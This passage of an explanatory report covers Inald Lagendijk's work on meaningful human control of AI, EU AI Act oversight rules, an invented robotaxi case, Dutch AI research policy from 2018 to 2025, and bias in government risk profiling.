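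Kozlovski raises a deeper problem. Tracking presupposes that the relevant reasons favour one option, but they may not. Suppose one applicant has more experience and another has more original ideas, and neither advantage outweighs the other. Software that produces a score will normally still rank one of them first. The balance of reasons does not support that ranking, so the manager who approves it cannot defend the choice by pointing to stronger reasons. More time and better explanations would not remove this difficulty, but they could at least help the manager see that there is a choice to make.

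### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act imposes a related duty on providers, who must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is generally high-risk. The version adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for such systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest, so employers should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

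The act matches the paper most closely on ability and authority. Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act sets no minimum time for oversight, though a lawyer could argue that 18 seconds per applicant is not effective.

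The other properties go further than Article 14. Article 14 requires people to understand the system, but it does not require the software's definition of competence to match the employer's and the applicants'. Providers must state a system's intended purpose, which is narrower than a moral operational design domain because applicants need not have a say in it. Elsewhere the act requires automatic logs and technical documentation, which would help with the backward link. The logs record events in the system, but the paper also calls for a record of human decisions and of whether the people who made them understood what was at stake.

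### An illustration: robotaxis on the freeway

The paper's automated car has a driver who must stay alert and take over on request. A robotaxi has no driver, which makes it a harder test. In an invented case that the paper does not discuss, several of a company's robotaxis enter a closed construction zone on a freeway, and another tries to get around police cars that are holding back traffic. Nobody is hurt, but the state bars the cars from freeways and the company suspends such trips.

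The cars can physically drive into the closure, but they ought not to, because road workers may be there. Either the company's limits on where the cars may operate do not cover such closures properly, or the cars do not keep to those limits. The attempt to pass the police cars suggests that the software and human drivers represent the situation differently. A human driver understands police cars blocking the lanes as an order to wait. The software may treat them as an obstacle to pass, though only the company's data could confirm that.

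Passengers have neither the ability nor the authority to drive the car, so by the paper's rule they are not responsible for how it drives. The company and the state have that authority and use it to control the fleet, but only after cars have gone where they should not, which is too late for those trips. The backward link would have to lead to the people who approved freeway driving, and to what they knew then about how the cars handled closures.

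Suppose the company can also show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That would be a strong argument for the cars' safety, but it would not answer the tracking question, because a car can crash rarely and still fail to respond to a police roadblock. A regulator can use the four properties to identify that failure, but not to decide how heavily to weigh it against the injuries the cars may prevent.

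## Advice on Dutch AI policy and statements in public debate

AIREA-NL, the national research agenda that Lagendijk's committee wrote in 2019, also raises the question of how to keep AI under meaningful human control. It was the last of four Dutch policy documents on AI in little more than a year, and most of its argument for urgency came from one of the other three.

### The documents before the research agenda

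The series began in 2018 with the AINED report, *AI voor Nederland* ("AI for the Netherlands"). Lagendijk took part in the AINED initiative but may not have written any of the report. Taskforce AI's *Algoritmen die werken voor iedereen* ("Algorithms that work for everyone", 2019) summarizes the report's findings. Dutch companies and researchers were doing well by European standards, but start-ups attracted little investment, universities had more AI students than they could handle, and the country's strong position in research was under pressure.

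The Taskforce prepared the Netherlands AI Coalition. Its eight members came from the employers' federation VNO-NCW, the economics ministry, the research institute TNO and four companies, with Lagendijk representing the ICT top team. The ministry helped prepare the paper but did not take responsibility for its contents.

The paper called AI a "winner-takes-all" technology. Whoever enters the market first keeps the trained algorithm and improves it with feedback from users, so the lead grows. For example, a Dutch hospital that rented a foreign diagnostic system might help improve it with every scan, while a later Dutch competitor would have no scans to learn from. The Taskforce also described a geopolitical race in which American AI served shareholders and Chinese AI served the state, and wanted a European alternative centred on people. It accepted that questions about ethics and privacy were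 legitimate, but warned that very restrictive rules would reduce AI's benefits to society as well as the economy.

In October 2019 the Nederlandse AI Coalitie turned these ideas into an action agenda. Within three years it wanted 400 extra AI researchers at Dutch institutions, a European AI centre in the Netherlands, and ten applications built and tested. It also planned a national fund with 2 billion euros of growth capital for start-ups. It listed several methods to get organisations to share data safely, including differential privacy and secure multiparty computation. Both come from Lagendijk's field, but dozens of representatives drew up the agenda, so their inclusion is not evidence that he added them.

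### The twelve questions of AIREA-NL

An expert committee of 29 people supplied the initial material for the *Artificial Intelligence Research Agenda for the Netherlands*. Twelve editors, including Lagendijk, then wrote a draft, put it out for public consultation and revised it (van den Bosch, van Dijck and colleagues, 2019). On 14 November 2019, Lagendijk and two fellow editors presented the agenda to Stan Gielen, the president of NWO (TU Delft, *First national research agenda for Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

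The agenda divides the life of an AI algorithm into four parts and asks three questions about each.

| Part | What researchers should find out |
|---|---|
| Creating AI components | How algorithms can keep learning reliably while in use; how to combine learning from data with reasoning from models; how to guarantee quality |
| Creating AI systems | How to design systems methodically; what data and knowledge infrastructure they need; how to predict the behaviour of the whole |
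| AI systems and humans | How people and AI can understand each other; how to build AI that deserves trust; how to design tasks for mixed teams |
| AI systems and society | How everyone can benefit; how to avoid repeating past injustices; how to build AI that takes account of values and norms |

Five further concerns are relevant to all twelve questions: responsibility, explainability, fit with human thinking and social life, use in new situations, and efficient use of data and energy. The agenda then applies the programme to thirteen research areas and ten fields of application, from farming to the courts.

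Its technical outlook has dated more than its questions about trust and responsibility. The editors thought the large gains from data-driven methods were starting to reach their limits, which was one reason they wanted to combine these methods with explicit models. Language models have since improved greatly, largely through more data and computing power.

On ethics, the agenda concentrates on fairness in automated decisions. For the hiring software from the 2022 paper, for example, researchers would have to ask which procedures protect applicants, such as a right to contest a rejection, and which decisions to leave to the manager or the software. They would also have to ask whether a society should allow software to score people's faces and voices at all. The agenda leaves that last question open, and explicitly includes the question of which uses of AI governments should ban.

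It requires an explanation to make sense to the person who uses the system and to lead to action where someone's rights are at stake, which takes more than opening up the algorithm. If an applicant learns that "tone of voice" lowered her score, the explanation is of little use unless someone will reconsider the score. The editors acknowledged that explanation can conflict with trade secrets, national security and sometimes performance, and they left the question of how to balance these to later research.

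The agenda raises meaningful human control of AI systems twice, under trust as a question of how to achieve it and under values as a question of how to ensure it during development and use. It does not define the term. The four properties that Lagendijk and his co-authors proposed two years later are one attempt at an answer. The agenda also usefully warns that understanding a system is not yet a reason to trust it. People may credit software with more understanding than it has, or reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm, and a sound design has to guard against both.

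### The argument of 2019

"It isn't five to twelve, it is five past twelve," Lagendijk said in November 2019 in *The Netherlands is losing ground in artificial intelligence*, an article in Cursor, the news magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology. He thought the country was falling behind because other countries were speeding up and daring to invest more, not because Dutch research was getting worse. A "talent race" was under way, and the United States, China, Germany and Sweden offered researchers much better terms.

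Lagendijk saw Dutch strengths in machine learning and in teaching ethics to machines. He explained that a self-driving car can learn the rules of the road, but some norms and values are harder to build in. He wanted politicians to see that AI mattered to society as well as to the economy. He argued that since AI would affect people's lives anyway, European values should govern how it did so, and the US and China should not "call the shots". In an interview with te Roller that year, he said the Netherlands had to find more funding immediately if it wanted to lead.

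The claim about investment was right at the time. The Taskforce noted that neighbouring countries were putting substantial extra public money into AI and that the Netherlands was not yet doing so. It is less clear how much would have been enough. The Taskforce's scenarios for extra public spending ran from 24 to 150 million euros a year. France had announced 1.5 billion euros over five years and Germany 3 billion over seven, or roughly 300 and 430 million a year. Because both countries are much larger, this came to about 4.50 euros per inhabitant per year in France and 5 in Germany, compared with less than 1.50 in the lowest Dutch scenario and almost 9 in the highest. A mid-range Dutch budget would therefore have matched the neighbours per person. Whether spending per person is the right measure depends on what the money is for. A large computing facility costs as much in a small country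 as in a large one, but a small country can pay a professor a competitive salary without a budget the size of Germany's.

NWO had warned that the Netherlands had dropped from fifth to fourteenth place in a ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights. Carlo van de Weijer, who directed Eindhoven's AI institute, doubted the ranking's value, remarking that there are as many lists as there are regions. His scepticism seems justified, because the index ranked governments by their potential to use AI. It was poor evidence about the quality of research or the departure of scientists, which were Lagendijk's subjects.

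Like Lagendijk, Van de Weijer was worried about investment elsewhere and disappointed by what the Dutch government was offering. But he thought the country could still catch up by excelling in its own specialities, especially AI combined with machines. He also believed that a good research environment and an affordable life could make up for some of the difference in pay.

### ALLAI's objection to the race

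ALLAI, a Dutch foundation for responsible AI, raised a more basic objection when NWO asked it to comment on the draft of AIREA-NL. In ALLAI's full advice, *Recommendations for the Artificial Intelligence Research Agenda for the Netherlands* (Muller, 2019), its president, Catelijne Muller, called talk of an AI race "both wrong and dangerous". She argued that responsible development mattered far more than speed and would help the technology advance. She added that Europe, as the largest market, could set conditions for AI and so influence the rest of the world.

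The editors did not take that advice. The final agenda still calls AI a "winner-take-all technology" and "a chess piece in the geopolitical race for power, talent and economic supremacy". Both are among five reasons for urgency, for which the agenda cites the Taskforce's paper. Lagendijk is the only person on both the Taskforce's membership list and the list of editors. That makes him a link between the two texts, but does not show that he chose the wording or defended it against ALLAI.

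In ALLAI's advice, Muller also proposed a research question on ensuring "human agency and oversight" in the development, deployment and use of AI. The final text contains nearly the same question, with "meaningful human control" inserted between agency and oversight. The editors probably took it from her, though only a comparison with the September draft could settle that. They did not make oversight a separate concern across the whole agenda, as she had proposed, or do so for technical robustness and safety.

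The quarrel over vocabulary reflects a real disagreement about how a small country gets a say in AI. Van den Bosch and colleagues wrote that a country can steer AI towards the good of society only if it helps to develop the technology. Muller relied on the power of the European market. The later EU AI Act partly supports her view, because it also binds foreign companies that sell their systems in Europe. But a regulator needs experts who can examine those systems, and a law cannot make a foreign company build the hospital software or the Dutch-language model that the Netherlands wants. Those are good reasons to pay for research, whether or not there is an AI race.

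### Funding since 2019

The large sum came through AiNed, the National Growth Fund programme, and TU Delft's *Smart systems provide support and also protect against prejudices* gives it as 300 million euros. The article is undated, but it describes Lagendijk as a member of the coalition's strategy team, on which he served in 2020 and 2021, and AiNed joined the Growth Fund in 2021. He welcomed the money because his research consisted of relatively small projects, and he hoped for large partnerships with the organisations that introduce and use AI. Spread over the seven years in the Taskforce's calculation, 300 million euros would be about 43 million a year, much closer to the bottom of the Taskforce's range than the top.

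By late 2025, new investment proposals were under discussion, including an AI Delta Plan, a position paper from AIC4NL and a study by the state investment company Invest-NL. In the open letter *Thoughtfully Shaping Our Digital Future* of 12 December 2025, Zaga, Guest, Dobbe and colleagues (2025) asked the parties forming a government to take a different course. They objected that the plans often rested on assumptions without scientific evidence and would favour a small group of investors and companies. The letter mentioned changes to dismissal law, the removal of intellectual property rights and faster licensing. They argued that investors would collect the returns while society might bear the risks.

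The signatories wanted the government to analyse a problem before considering whether AI could help. They also asked for better-funded regulators, an end to unregulated experiments in public spaces, and a public AI council with broad representation from civil society. They were very sceptical about what AI can deliver, but their question about who gains and who pays would remain even if the technology did everything its investors hope.

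The page counted 757 signatures and listed 700 of them. Antal van den Bosch, José van Dijck and Holger Hoos, who edited AIREA-NL with Lagendijk, signed the letter. So did Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, who is named first on the 2022 paper. The letter criticises the word "race", which the three editors had let stand in 2019. They may have changed their minds or never have liked the word.

Inald Lagendijk is not among the listed signatories; the Arnoud Lagendijk who signed the letter is someone else. No evidence has been found that Inald Lagendijk wrote or endorsed any of the plans, and the absence of his signature does not mean he supports them. His earlier seat on the AiNed board does not make him responsible for AIC4NL's paper. The letter predates the new government's decisions, so it cannot show which proposals went ahead in 2026.

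### Digitisation as something people build

Lagendijk made his most general public statement about technology in an interview with Leiden-Delft-Erasmus about The Digital Society, the joint programme of the Dutch universities. The interview is undated, but it uses the title he received in December 2017 and announces a conference for 27 November, so it almost certainly dates from the autumn of 2018 or later. He said that digitisation is "not something that just happens to us, it has to be constructed", so people have to decide what they want on matters such as security and privacy.

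A year later, the Taskforce drew almost the same contrast when it asked whether the country would let AI come at it or help to shape it. It also called the introduction of AI inescapable. People can shape something whose arrival they cannot prevent, so the two statements are compatible, but together they leave out the choice not to use AI for a particular task. Muller's advice to NWO explicitly included that choice, and the 2025 letter contains the complaint that policymakers often justify rushed decisions by calling them inevitable. Lagendijk's own sentence allows for the choice not to use AI, because people who construct something can also decide against it, but he did not say so in the interview.

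Lagendijk said that news coverage of digitisation was largely negative at the time, although digitisation also brought great benefits, and that scientists could help people deal constructively with both the opportunities and the risks. Forty professors had agreed to spend time on the programme. He thought getting involved took some courage but expected the collaboration between disciplines to be very fruitful. The universities were also recruiting postdoctoral researchers to collect questions from the government for the research agenda. At first the universities paid for the work themselves, but they hoped to attract enough outside money for the programme to run independently.

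In the later TU Delft article he went further, arguing that researchers should show that engineers can build society's values into a system, as well as insisting that they ought to. This standard is demanding, and it is fair to apply it to his own programmes. By that measure, the small number of technical results on AiTech's public list is a weakness.

### Prejudice in risk profiling

The same article contains his main comments on AI in justice and security. He was asked whether the government had considered possible harm to the public when it introduced risk profiling, in which software picks out people or cases for closer inspection. Lagendijk answered, "Preferences and prejudices are part of society," and said Delft wanted to develop systems that protect people against them while supporting work on rights and security. His method was to include legal, ethical and social requirements in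 the design from the start, which the article calls justice, security and human control "by design". Researchers were "slowly but surely" discovering how to do this.

Careful design can keep inspectors' prejudice out of a risk ranking. Suppose that 2% of benefit claims are fraudulent in each of two neighbourhoods. Inspectors distrust the first and check 1,000 claims there, but only 200 in the second. They find 20 fraudulent claims in the first and 4 in the second. Software that learns from the number of cases will rate the first neighbourhood five times as risky and send even more inspectors there. A careful designer would divide the cases by the number of checks and get 2% for both.

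If inspectors in the first neighbourhood also record ten honest mistakes as fraud, the rate there rises to 3%, and no one can tell why from the figures. To correct this, someone would have to re-examine the files, ideally without knowing where they came from. Software can therefore reduce a prejudice that its designers know how to look for, but it can just as easily make an undetected one look like a neutral score. One advantage it has over a human official is that an auditor can run it on thousands of test cases to see whether it treats groups differently.

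AIREA-NL is more wary than Lagendijk was in the interview. On legal decisions, it acknowledges possible benefits from predicting case outcomes and profiling risks, but raises concerns about fundamental rights and the balance of power between the branches of government. The data often contain unknown biases, and there are no adequate ways to hold such systems to account. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents as fraudsters, and Zaga and colleagues cite the part that automated processes played in the harm.

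His Delft colleague Michel van Eeten, a professor of cybersecurity governance, was also cautious in the article. He said that many smart systems had not done what their users thought, which created a false sense of security. He added that statistics had needed about a century to get rid of its biggest pitfalls, and that AI was only at the start. Lagendijk described an aim and a way of working towards it, but did not point to a profiling system that had reduced prejudice in practice.

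### Regulation, generative AI and extreme risks

Searches found no public statement by Lagendijk on ChatGPT, other generative AI or the regulation of AI, and the interviews described here contain none on the EU AI Act or on extreme risks from AI. None of the twelve questions in AIREA-NL is about systems that escape human control altogether, and it uses "human alignment" mainly to mean fitting AI to human thinking and social life.
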